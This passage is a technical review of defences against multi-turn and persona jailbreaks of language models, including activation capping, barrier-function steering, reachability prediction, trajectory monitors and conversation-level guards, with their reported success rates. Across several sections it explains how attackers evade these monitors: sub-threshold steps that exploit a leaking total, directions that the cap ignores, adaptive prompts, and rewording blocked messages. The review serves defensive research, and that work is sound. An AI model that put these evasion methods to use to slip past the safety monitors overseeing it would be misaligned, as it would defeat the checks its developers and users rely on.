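The product h·v is the state's position on the axis. Suppose τ is 5. If the state is at 3, min(3 − 5, 0) is −2, so the rule adds 2v and moves the state up to 5. If the state is at 8, the minimum is 0 and the state doesn't move. The "cap" is therefore a floor on the state's position, which limits how far it can move from the assistant end. The rule doesn't change the parts of the state perpendicular to v.

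The rule had to act in several layers at once to be useful, so Lu and colleagues tried many ranges of neighbouring layers. The best were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The best threshold was the 25th percentile of the positions recorded while the models answered as themselves or in character. This threshold is close to the average for the models' ordinary answers, so the rule probably also shifts many harmless replies slightly.

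With these settings, harmful responses to 1,100 persona-based jailbreak prompts fell by nearly 60%. The models' overall performance did not drop on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The 60% figure may be somewhat optimistic, because Lu and colleagues used the same kind of test to choose the settings. The attacks worked 65% to 89% of the time without the cap, so a 60% reduction would still leave them working roughly 26% to 35% of the time.

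They also replayed conversations in which a model had drifted into encouraging a user's delusions or isolation. With the cap on, the models gave more sensible answers. However, the user's messages were prerecorded, so the simulated user couldn't push harder in response to the new answers, as an attacker would.

The accumulation view would suggest capping as a defence, because if small pushes add up along v, the cap prevents any number of them from taking the state below τ in the capped layers. But the cap's success isn't evidence that the axis is a slow direction, since it reverses the sudden move caused by a single persona jailbreak instruction as easily as it reverses gradual drift. In one uncapped conversation, Qwen even returned to the assistant's range after a series of ordinary how-to questions. An earlier push may have decayed, or the questions may have pushed the state back.

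The cap also does not limit movement in any other direction. In the two-coordinate system described earlier, a push of 0.1 to the second coordinate moves the first by 1, and a clamp that keeps the second coordinate within 0.2 of zero would not prevent this. In a language model, an attacker could look for a direction that is nearly perpendicular to the Assistant Axis and that later layers amplify. The contrast between "demon" and "angel" in Lu and colleagues' earlier experiment suggests that other directions matter.

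### A learned boundary

Instead of relying on a single direction, a defender can learn a region of safe states. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, did this for layer 20 of four models. They collected replies to harmful prompts and used a classifier to label each reply safe or unsafe. They gave every token's hidden state the label of the whole reply, so even the innocuous opening words of an unsafe reply counted as unsafe. They then trained small neural networks to compute a number b(h) that is positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones.

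In control theory, such a b can serve as a barrier function. The idea is to control the system so that

db/dt ≥ −αb

where α is a positive constant. While b is positive, it can shrink only in proportion to its size, so it may approach zero but can't cross it. If b is negative, it has to rise.

Their method, BarrierSteer, turns this into a rule for each token. Let u be the change in the state since the previous token. The rule picks the u that is closest to the model's own change, h(t) − h(t−1), and satisfies

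∇b(h(t))·u + αb(h(t)) ≥ 0

The gradient ∇b is the direction in which b rises fastest. The method replaces h(t) with h(t−1) + u. The solution has a formula, so the defender doesn't need to search for it at every token.

Suppose b rises by 1 for each unit the state moves along one direction, and α is 0.1. If b was 1 at the previous token and is −2 at the current one, the model's own change lowered b by 3. The rule requires b to rise by at least 0.1 × 2, or 0.2, from its previous value, so the corrected state has b = 1.2. If b instead went from −5 to −6, the rule would require a rise of 0.6, which gives −4.4. That is still on the unsafe side, so one correction doesn't always bring the state back to safety.

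BarrierSteer acts only when b is negative, meaning the state has already crossed the boundary, so it doesn't resist slow drift within the safe region.

Tran and colleagues prove that their update satisfies the constraint, but they say this isn't a worst-case guarantee. The guarantee depends on b agreeing with what is actually harmful, which a network trained on a finite set of replies can't ensure. It also depends on a very simple model of the dynamics, in which the next state is the previous state plus whatever change the controller chooses. In a transformer, the state at the next token depends on that token and on the cache, so correcting one state doesn't keep the next one safe, and the rule has to be applied again at each token. The layers after the correction can also turn an apparently safe state into harmful text. On the amplification view this is a serious gap, because a difference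 too small to change the sign of b at layer 20 could grow in later layers.

Known attacks still succeeded far less often with the defence in place. Across nine kinds of attack, the average success rate fell from 51% to 0.8% in Ministral-8B, from 24% to 0.7% in Qwen2-1.5B, from 19.5% to zero in Gemma-2-9B and from 6% to 1.3% in Llama-2-7B. The harmful requests in the test were new, but the training data came from the same nine kinds of attack.

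Choosing the correction to suit each state seems to matter. When Tran and colleagues used the same barrier only to decide when to add a fixed steering vector, attacks on Gemma still succeeded 18% of the time. With directional ablation, which removes a fixed direction from the state, attacks succeeded 12.5% of the time.

The side effects were mostly small at these settings. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than two points, and Qwen took about 12% longer to generate its replies. But Qwen's score on school mathematics problems fell from 25% to 13%. Three other steering methods caused nearly the same drop, so something in the shared set-up may be responsible.

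A defender can also train separate barriers for different kinds of harm and combine them:

B = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁) + e^(−κb₂) + …)

B is always lower than the smallest of the individual barriers, so a positive B means they are all positive. For example, B is 0.69 when κ = 1 and two barriers have values of 1 and 2. Combining 14 barriers cut Qwen's rate of harmful replies from 23% to 0.9%, compared with an average of 4.7% for a single barrier.

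The settings behind that result probably also make the model much less useful. The experiment used κ = 0.01, which puts B about 264 below the average of the 14 barriers, so the corrections are likely to be large. It also used α = 1, a strength that made Qwen refuse 77% of harmless prompts and lowered its general knowledge score from 56% to 38% in the tests with the nine attacks. Tran and colleagues report neither figure for the combined barriers.

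### Predicting where a reply will end

A barrier judges the present state, but a state can look safe and still lead to harm. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, therefore try to predict harm before it appears in the text. They start from the backward reachable set, the set of states from which a system can end in failure within a given time. Their main version counts a reply as a failure if it is harmful at any point up to the time limit, even if it ends well. (Control theorists call the resulting set a backward reachable tube.)

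To define failure, they used a classifier trained on tweets that estimates the probability c that a text is offensive. The score ℓ = 0.5 − c is negative once the text is more likely offensive than not. The value function is the lowest score from the present token t to the end of the reply at T:

V(z(t)) = the minimum of ℓ(z(s)) for s from t to T

Here z(t) is the activation at layer 20 for the newest token. If the scores at four successive tokens are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, V is −0.2 at all four, so it gives a warning three tokens before the text becomes offensive.

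Nobody can compute V this way while the model is still writing, because the later scores don't exist yet. Karnik and Bansal therefore trained a small network to predict V from z(t) alone. The training uses the fact that

V(z(t)) = min(ℓ(z(t)), V(z(t+1)))

which carries a low score at the end of a reply back to the states that came before it. They added a small weight on the present score to this target. They also trained a simpler version that gives every state the verdict on the finished reply.

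For Llama-2-7B, the main version caught 98.5% of offensive completions but also flagged 25% of inoffensive ones. The simpler version caught 96% and flagged 16%. Even a good detector produces many false alarms when harm is rare. In one test set, this model gave offensive completions to 14% of the prompts. At that rate, the main version would raise about 354 alarms per 1,000 completions, about 215 of them false.

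Karnik and Bansal tabulate the position of the first alarm, which came on average between the 7th and 12th token of the reply, depending on the model. They say that the warning comes 7 to 10 tokens ahead on average, but the tabulated figures don't measure how much later the offensive text would have appeared. In individual examples, the alarm does come several tokens before an insult.

The same network can also be used to steer the model. When V falls to a chosen threshold, the method tries random changes to the hidden state, of length up to R, and keeps the one with the highest predicted V. Among prompts that had led to offensive replies, this made between 54% (Falcon-7B) and 85% (Qwen2-1.5B) of the new replies inoffensive. The same tweet classifier was used to define failure and score the results, so some new replies may only avoid wording it recognises, and politely worded dangerous instructions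 would count as safe.

The pushes aren't always small either. For Qwen, R was 100, although the longest layer-20 activation had a length of 80. The replies also became less relevant to the prompts. In one example, a steered Llama-2-7B generated a question about how the reader would feel in the shoes of a snowstorm.

The method has a more basic limit as a defence against an attacker, because Karnik and Bansal trained V on a model that always picks its most likely next token and receives no outside input. V therefore predicts how the current reply will end but not what the user's next message could do. To account for attacks, the backward reachable set would have to contain every state from which some attack leads to failure. An attacker could build up a displacement over several turns, and V might stay positive until the last one.

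The network also takes only the newest token's activation as input, not the cache, so it can't distinguish two conversations that have the same activation at that token but will continue differently. Early warning is most plausible when the state moves gradually towards harm. A tiny push that decides between two almost equally likely tokens may hardly change V until the model has chosen one.

### Following the path of a reply

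Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) base the defence in *TrajGuard* explicitly on accumulation. They argue that a jailbreak can hide its purpose in the prompt, but that the hidden state moves towards a harmful region as the model writes its answer.

TrajGuard first needs a map of harmless and harmful states. Liu and colleagues recorded the hidden states for 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions, and chose the eight layers that best revealed jailbreaks. In each layer they calculated the centre and spread of both groups. During a reply, the risk at each token is

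r = (distance to the harmless centre) − (distance to the malicious centre)

The distance gives more weight to directions in which the group varies little. TrajGuard averages r over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then over the eight layers. If m(t) is the result, the running score is

p(t) = αm(t) + (1 − α)p(t−1)

If the score stays at or above a threshold for three tokens in a row, TrajGuard pauses the reply and has a judge check whether the text so far is harmful. The judge is normally the same model with a special prompt. An "unsafe" verdict ends the reply, while a "safe" verdict resets the score and lets the model continue.

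For example, with α = 0.2 and a threshold of 3, a lasting jump in m to 5 raises p through 1, 1.8, 2.4 and 2.95 to 3.4 at the fifth token, and TrajGuard calls the judge at the seventh. If m is 10 for two tokens and then returns to zero, p reaches 3.6 but falls to 2.9 at the next token, so TrajGuard doesn't call the judge. The detector is itself a slow mode, with a time constant of about 4.5 tokens in this example, and is designed to filter out brief disturbances.

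A brief push can still trigger an alarm later if it makes the model begin a harmful answer, because the harmful text that follows will keep the score high. TrajGuard can thus catch an attack that works by amplification, but only once the model has started writing harmful text. Most attacks triggered the alarm after 18 to 33 tokens on average, and one that hides the request inside nested stories took 86. A service that displays text as the model writes it would already have shown those tokens to the user.

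Liu and colleagues tested 12 kinds of attack on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With the defence, the average success rate fell from 52% to 2% in Llama-2-7B, from 57% to 4% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 75% to 10% in Mistral-7B, and from 75% to 5% in Vicuna-7B. The success rate of one multi-turn attack fell from 68–85% to 5–14%. This is encouraging because Bullwinkel and colleagues' classifiers often labelled harmful replies as harmless after a gradual conversation. But a reply counted as a success only if GPT-4o gave it a harmfulness score of 5, so these figures leave out milder harm.

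TrajGuard added 5.2 milliseconds per token in Vicuna. It caused no false alarms on ordinary instructions and raised refusals of harmless but sensitive questions by 1.5 percentage points. Most of that precision comes from the judge, since false alarms on harmless prompts rose by 18.4 points without it. The position of the hidden state is therefore useful for deciding when to look more closely, but unreliable for deciding on its own whether a request is harmful. The judge is also a weakness, because an attacker who can disguise a request from the model may be able to disguise the reply from the judge. Coded requests still succeeded 10% to 19% of the time. When Liu and colleagues used a separate judge trained on examples of such attacks, the rate fell to between 4% and 10%.

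TrajGuard still needs a fixed map of harmful states. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accumulate a signal in much the same way but without a map. They measure how widely the model spreads its attention, compared with when it was reading the prompt, and keep a smoothed total, C, between 0 and 1. They then multiply one layer's update at the most recent tokens by ω = 1 − βC, where β is a constant and ω cannot fall below −1. They report better average protection and fewer false refusals than seven other defences on three models.

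Damping a layer weakens its amplification but also makes its decaying directions decay more slowly. If R is the Jacobian of the layer's update, damping changes the Jacobian of the whole layer from I + R to about I + ωR. With ω = 0.2, a direction that the layer used to triple grows by a factor of 1.4, and one that it used to halve keeps 90% of its size. With ω = −1, the direction that used to halve would grow by half instead.

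### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these results come from attacks not designed to defeat the defence being tested. Lu and colleagues took their jailbreaks from an existing collection. Karnik and Bansal leave adaptive attackers to future work, and Liu and colleagues say that attackers with full knowledge of TrajGuard and the model remain an open problem.

Such attackers will probably do better. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes an attack that exploited the design of an earlier hidden-state detector. The detector monitored one layer for each of two concepts and raised an alarm only if it detected both, so hiding one was enough to evade it.

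Tran and colleagues did test an adaptive attack, which refines its prompts against the model while BarrierSteer is running. They say that their main results use α = 0.01, but for three of the four models the figures match α = 0.1 in their more detailed results. The detailed results give both strengths:

| Model | Attack success, no defence | With α = 0.01 | With α = 0.1 | Harmless prompts refused, no defence | With α = 0.01 | With α = 0.1 |
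|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 73% | 53% | 28% | 35% | 32% |
| Ministral-8B | 74% | 61% | 20% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-2-7B | 72% | 19% | 2% | 42% | 44% | 43% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 62% | 25% | 13% | 28% | 29% | 60% |

BarrierSteer protected Llama-2-7B almost completely and caused hardly any extra refusals. It also worked well on Ministral at the higher strength, but on Qwen the extra protection came with twice as many refusals of harmless prompts. On Gemma, it stopped all nine known kinds of attack at both strengths, but at α = 0.01 the adaptive attack succeeded as often as it did without any defence. The 53% at α = 0.1 is an average over runs with a standard deviation of 23 points.

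Stronger correction didn't help Gemma. The adaptive attack still succeeded 67% of the time at α = 1. If the barrier had classed the states as harmful but corrected them too weakly, a hundredfold increase in α should have made a clear difference. More likely, the attack found prompts whose states the barrier classed as safe. Recording b during the successful attacks would show whether it did. The attacker changed only the prompt, so a defender can't assume that text is too limited to get around a learned boundary.

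## Defences that act on the conversation

A defender can watch for gradual influence without access to the activations, because anyone who runs a chat service can read the transcript, even if the service uses another company's model. A text-based defence can estimate how risky a conversation has become and refuse to continue, or change the text to undo the influence.

### A running total that leaks

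The obvious way to catch an attack made of small steps is to add the steps up. Suppose a guard gives each message a risk score from 0 to 10 and blocks any message that scores above 5. It also keeps a running total

p(t) = ρp(t−1) + r(t)

where r(t) is the score of message t and ρ is the share of the old total that the guard keeps at each turn. The guard ends the conversation when p reaches 10. If ρ = 0.8 and all of an attacker's messages score 3, every message passes the limit of 5. But the total goes through 3, 5.4, 7.3 and 8.9 to 10.1, so the guard ends the conversation at the fifth message.

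A more patient attacker can exploit the leak, 1 − ρ. A steady score of r takes the total towards r/(1 − ρ), so messages that score 10(1 − ρ) never trigger the guard. The damage they can do depends on how long their effect on the model lasts. In the table below, each message displaces the model's state by its score, and 96% of the displacement survives each turn. (That is the factor estimated earlier for continued rule-following.)

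| Share of the total kept (ρ) | Message at which a steady score of 3 triggers the guard | Highest steady score that never triggers it | Displacement that this score builds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never | 5 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 5th | 2 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 4th | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 4th | 0 | 0 |

The guard's total should therefore leak no faster than the model's displacement decays. At ρ = 0.96 the two match, and the displacement can't exceed the threshold of 10. If the model instead rereads old messages in the transcript, their effect may not fade at all, and only a total without a leak would track it. But harmless messages would then add up too. A user whose messages average 0.4, perhaps because they mention medicines, would trigger the guard at the 25th message without a leak, but never at ρ = 0.95.

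This example also assumes that the scores measure how far each message pushes the model. If every message in an attack looks harmless on its own and scores zero, adding up the scores won't help. A guard against such attacks has to judge each message in the context of the earlier ones.

### Summarising the dialogue or rereading it

Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, use a learned state instead of a running total. An embedding model turns the user's k-th message and the model's reply into vectors uₖ and zₖ. Two small networks, f and g, then model the dialogue as

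xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ) and zₖ = g(xₖ, uₖ)

where the state x has 768 numbers and starts at zero. Training teaches g to predict the embedding of the real reply, so x has to carry whatever helps with that prediction from earlier turns.

A third network predicts how harmful the next reply will be on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 counts as unsafe. Let h be the predicted probability of the unsafe grade minus that of the likeliest safe grade. The guard passes a message only if

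h(xₖ₋₁, uₖ) + η < 0

where η is a safety margin of zero or more. If the unsafe grade has a probability of 0.30 and the likeliest safe grade 0.45, h is −0.15 and the message passes.

The neural barrier function is the highest value of h + η over all the messages a user might plausibly send next. If it is negative, no such message should jailbreak the model from the present state, according to the predictor. Hu and colleagues prove that a dialogue stays safe if the function is negative at every turn for both the present state and the next one. Because nobody can check every possible message, they trained the networks on messages from three known attacks and assumed these were the worst. The proof therefore gives no guarantee against other attacks. Unlike the barrier functions on activations in *BarrierSteer* (2026), this one only controls whether a message reaches the model.

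The guard was trained on conversations with GPT-3.5 but also protected other models. On GPT-4o, it cut the success rate of ActorAttack, which approaches a harmful goal through related topics, from 60% to 3.5%. The success rate of Crescendo, which escalates gradually, fell from 56.5% to 26%.

These results used η = 0.001, a small value for a difference between probabilities. On Llama-3-8B, raising η from zero to 0.001 cut Crescendo's success rate from 36% to 18%. It also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 64.5% to 46.7%, because the guard blocked unfamiliar questions that came without context. Many messages must therefore score within 0.001 of the boundary. The training method is a likely cause, since its safety penalties vanish as soon as h drops below zero.

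In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) compared this guard with their own defence, also called TRACE. They ran seven multi-turn attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, with 120 harmful goals. The table gives the success rates.

| Attack | No defence | Neural barrier | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICON | 86.7% | 7.5% | 1.7% |
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| AMA | 48.3% | 31.7% | 19.2% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 60.0% | 14.2% |
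| FITD | 80.8% | 74.2% | 20.0% |
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 85.8% | 20.8% |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 98.3% | 87.4% | 21.7% |
| Average | 74.9% | 50.6% | 14.5% |

The barrier multiplied ICON's effort per successful attack by 31, but it less than doubled the effort for five of the seven attacks. The guard had trained on Crescendo and not on ICON, so familiarity doesn't explain the pattern. The comparison comes from a competitor, and the barrier's results depend heavily on η. A larger margin would probably have stopped more attacks, but Hu and colleagues found that it also reduces the model's general knowledge.

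For TRACE, Miah and colleagues trained Llama to write a short analysis of the whole conversation before each reply, instead of keeping a separate state. The analysis lists signs of manipulation, such as gradual escalation, and makes the strongest case for both a harmless and a harmful reading. It ends with a risk score from 1 to 5, which determines whether the model answers, answers with caution or declines. During attacks, the model listed at least one sign of manipulation on 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns. The training data included five of the seven attacks, but the defence also worked against the other two, AMA and FITD. The model fully answered 93% of harmless but sensitive requests, both with and without the defence.

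Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, also have a model reread the transcript, but without any training. One prompt asks for a risk score R from 1 to 5 for the new message. Others ask whether the history looks like an attack and whether the previous reply could help someone cause harm. The combined score is

F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4)·H

where H is zero if neither the history nor the previous reply raised a flag, and positive otherwise. The factor in front of H shrinks as R rises, because a message that is dangerous by itself needs no support from the history. Take H = 2 as an illustration. A message with R = 3 then scores 3 after an innocent history and 4 after a suspicious one. THRD answers normally up to a score of 2, answers with restrictions up to 3.5 and refuses above that. It also adds a penalty if the score has not fallen over three turns, and after one refusal it refuses everything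 that follows.

In THRD, the model rereads the whole history at each turn, and that history counts only as suspicious or not. Although THRD is described in terms of accumulated risk, it doesn't add up the scores of past turns, so an attacker can't simply wait for a total to decay.

Checking the conversation history and the previous reply made the defence much more effective against X-Teaming, an attack that several AI agents plan and revise together. X-Teaming succeeded against Llama-3-8B 87% of the time with no defence and 1.6% of the time against Ma and colleagues' full system. Without those checks, it succeeded 33% of the time.

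This is weak evidence of slow accumulation, though, because THRD stopped 74% of X-Teaming attacks on Qwen2.5-7B and 91% of those on Llama by the second turn. Shuffling the history raised another attack's success rate by only about half a percentage point, so the content of the earlier turns mattered much more than their order. Ma and colleagues concede that attacks spread over much longer conversations could do better.

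The analysis is also slow, taking 15 to 22 seconds per turn on one consumer graphics card. And THRD examines a reply only after the user has received it, which may be too late. *One Turn Too Late* instead looks for the earliest turn at which the next reply would give the user enough to cause harm, so that a service can withhold that reply.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

All of these guards need a threshold, and *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) gives a method for choosing one. Let s be a score that falls as a conversation looks more dangerous. The guard halts the conversation as soon as s drops to λ or below. To set λ, the developer collects n attack conversations, marks the first harmful reply in each, and picks the lowest λ that halts at least (n + 1)γ of the attacks in time, where γ is the share of attacks the developer wants to stop. With 60 attacks and γ = 0.9,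 the guard must halt at least 55 in time.

The guard will then stop a new attack in time with probability at least γ. Each attack has a lowest λ that would stop it in time. If the new attack comes from the same pool as the other 60, its lowest λ is equally likely to hold any rank among the 61. The chance that the new attack is among the 55 easiest to stop is therefore 55/61, or just over 90%.

The proof assumes that the conversations are exchangeable, which means their order carries no information. Attackers can adapt freely within a conversation, but the guarantee can fail if they switch to methods the calibration set doesn't cover. When Zhang and colleagues calibrated on some attack strategies and tested on others, the guarantee held in most cases but not all.

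The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, since a guard that halts every conversation satisfies it. With only 15 attacks in the calibration set, a developer who asks for a guarantee above 15/16, or about 94%, gets such a guard.

The number of false alarms at a given γ depends on the score. Zhang and colleagues combined existing jailbreak classifiers with a measure of how much the latest reply differs from the most similar harmless ones. When set to wrongly halt 5% of harmless conversations, their best guards missed 3% to 13% of automated attacks. They missed 20% of attacks written by people when the target model had its normal safety behaviour, and 47% when its instructions favoured compliance. In the latter case, allowing false alarms in 12% of harmless conversations reduced the share of missed attacks to 24%.

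Conf-Guard sets an alarm but doesn't accumulate evidence, because most of these scores depend only on the latest turn. Adding the conversation history made one of the classifiers, LlamaGuard-3, worse in five of six comparisons. But the calibration works with any score, so a developer could use it to set the threshold for a leaky total.

False alarms also add up over a conversation. If a guard wrongly refuses 1% of harmless messages, each independently, and every refusal is permanent, it will cut off 18% of harmless conversations by the 20th message. Ma and colleagues measured THRD's false refusals on single questions, so the rise they report, 2.8 percentage points in both models, doesn't include this effect. Permanent refusal does help block attacks, since X-Teaming's success rate against Llama rose from 1.6% to 5.2% without it.

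### Correcting the conversation

Chen and colleagues based a defence, SafeEnd, on their account of many-shot attacks. They reasoned that if harmful examples push the model's state away from refusal, an example of a refusal should push it back. SafeEnd adds one fixed example, a harmful request followed by a refusal, after the user's request, and doesn't block anything.

Across four attacks and two sets of harmful requests, the defence cut the average attack success rate from 76.7% to 2.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 1.9% in Qwen2.5-7B. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it could also be tested on GPT-4o, where Crescendo's success rate on one set of requests fell from 100% to zero. In Llama, false refusals rose by less than half a percentage point on both tests.

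Placing the example at the end of a many-shot attack on Llama cut the attack's success rate to 4.2%, far below the rates reported earlier for the start and the middle. Another method, which puts ten safety examples in the prompt, lowered the rate only from 63.5% to 55%.

These results are evidence against the idea that the refusal example cancels the drift. An example placed after the request can't move the request's state back, because earlier tokens can't attend to later ones. It can only affect the state from which the model writes its reply. If one refusal pushed the state back by a fixed amount, a long enough attack should overcome it, but the success rate stayed at about 4% or less in four models as the attack grew from 32 to 256 examples.

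A more likely explanation is that text at the end of the prompt strongly influences the model. The service can always put its own text there, which is an advantage over goal reminders given only every few turns. But SafeEnd uses the same example in every conversation, so an attacker who knows the example can tailor the rest of the prompt to it.

For a system that acts in the world, refusing can itself cause harm. A car keeps moving when the model that steers it declines to answer. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore built a guard, ReGuard, that replaces a dangerous action with one that leads back to safety. Let ℓ be the margin of safety, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value of a state is

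V = the maximum, over all ways of acting, of the lowest future ℓ

The safe set contains every state with V ≥ 0, from which at least one course of action avoids failure. Karnik and Bansal's value function, by contrast, predicted where the model's usual behaviour would lead. ReGuard estimates the same quantity for each action the model proposes. If the value is positive, the action goes ahead; otherwise, ReGuard substitutes one with a higher value.

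Suppose a shopping agent has a $90 basket, a $50 budget and time to remove two items. If it removes items worth $25 and $20, it ends at $45. If it first removes a $5 item, the lowest total it can reach is $60, so failure is certain before the agent gets to the checkout. A guard that looks only one step ahead would miss this. Pandya and colleagues saw the same problem in simulated driving, where a guard trained to predict only immediate collisions stepped in too late for a recovery policy to help much.

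A one-billion-parameter model was trained by reinforcement learning in simulators, using text descriptions of the situation. When it drove by itself, it reached the goal safely 77% of the time, compared with 40% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 85% for a controller that knew the true positions. When it advised a simulated driver, failures fell from 55% to 25%. When the driver listened only to urgent warnings, failures fell from 68% to 57%. In the shopping task, it kept seven of eight baskets within budget, as did GPT-4o.

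However, ReGuard was overconfident in the driving tests. It approved 44% of the proposed actions from which its recovery policy failed to avoid a crash. The experiments didn't include an attacker. To use the method against jailbreaks, a developer would need a simulator of persistent attackers and a reliable signal of harm. Pandya and colleagues say such simulators are still lacking in many settings.

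### A limit on rewriting prompts

Another option is to rewrite each prompt before the model reads it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a limit on defences of this kind. Let f(x) measure how harmful the model's output is for prompt x, and call x safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ. The defence is a function D that replaces x with D(x). It can't have all three of these properties:

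- **Continuity:** similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- **Utility preservation:** every safe prompt stays as it is.
- **Completeness:** f(D(x)) is below τ for every prompt.

The theorem assumes that f is continuous, that some prompts are safe and others score above τ, and that the space of prompts is connected, which means it is all in one piece. (It also needs a mild technical condition, that any two different prompts have separate neighbourhoods.)

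Because D is continuous, the set of prompts it leaves unchanged includes its own limit points. This set contains all the safe prompts, so it also contains their limit points. In a connected space, at least one of these limit points, z, is not itself safe. D leaves z unchanged, and f(z) = τ because f is continuous.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Suppose prompts are numbers from 0 to 1, with harm f(x) = x and a threshold of τ = 0.5. A defence can leave x alone up to 0.5 and replace it with 1 − x above that, so 0.6 becomes 0.4. This defence is continuous and preserves safe prompts, and it fails only at 0.5, where the harm reaches the threshold but doesn't exceed it.

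Bhatt and colleagues also prove a stronger version, in which a whole region of prompts stays above τ. Suppose D stretches distances by a factor of at most K, and f changes by at most ℓ per unit of distance between a prompt and its rewrite. (This ℓ is a slope, not Pandya and colleagues' safety margin.) The region exists if harm rises from z at a rate above ℓ(K + 1) in some direction. In the example, K and ℓ are both 1, so the rate would have to exceed 2, but it is only 1. Harm must therefore rise faster in some direction than it changes along the defence's own rewrites. Bhatt and colleagues report that it did in both of the tested models that had unsafe prompts, but the condition would fail for a defence that moved prompts along the steepest direction.

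Real prompts are strings of tokens, which are separate points and don't form a connected space. Bhatt and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to continuous surfaces fitted through measured prompts. They also prove a version for finite sets, in which a complete defence must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This need not be a serious drawback, since a defence could turn many harmful requests into the same harmless one.

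The theorem doesn't rule out safety training, changes to the model's architecture, output filters or human review. It also doesn't cover guards that can reject a prompt, such as Hu and colleagues' filter, THRD and Conf-Guard. SafeEnd adds text to safe prompts too, so a relaxed version of the theorem applies to it. If the rewrite changes the scores of safe prompts by at most ε, some prompt at the threshold keeps a score of at least τ − ε, which still allows every output to be safe. Guards that reject prompts fall outside the theorem because they accept some prompts and reject nearly identical ones, so an attacker can keep rewording a blocked message until a version passes.
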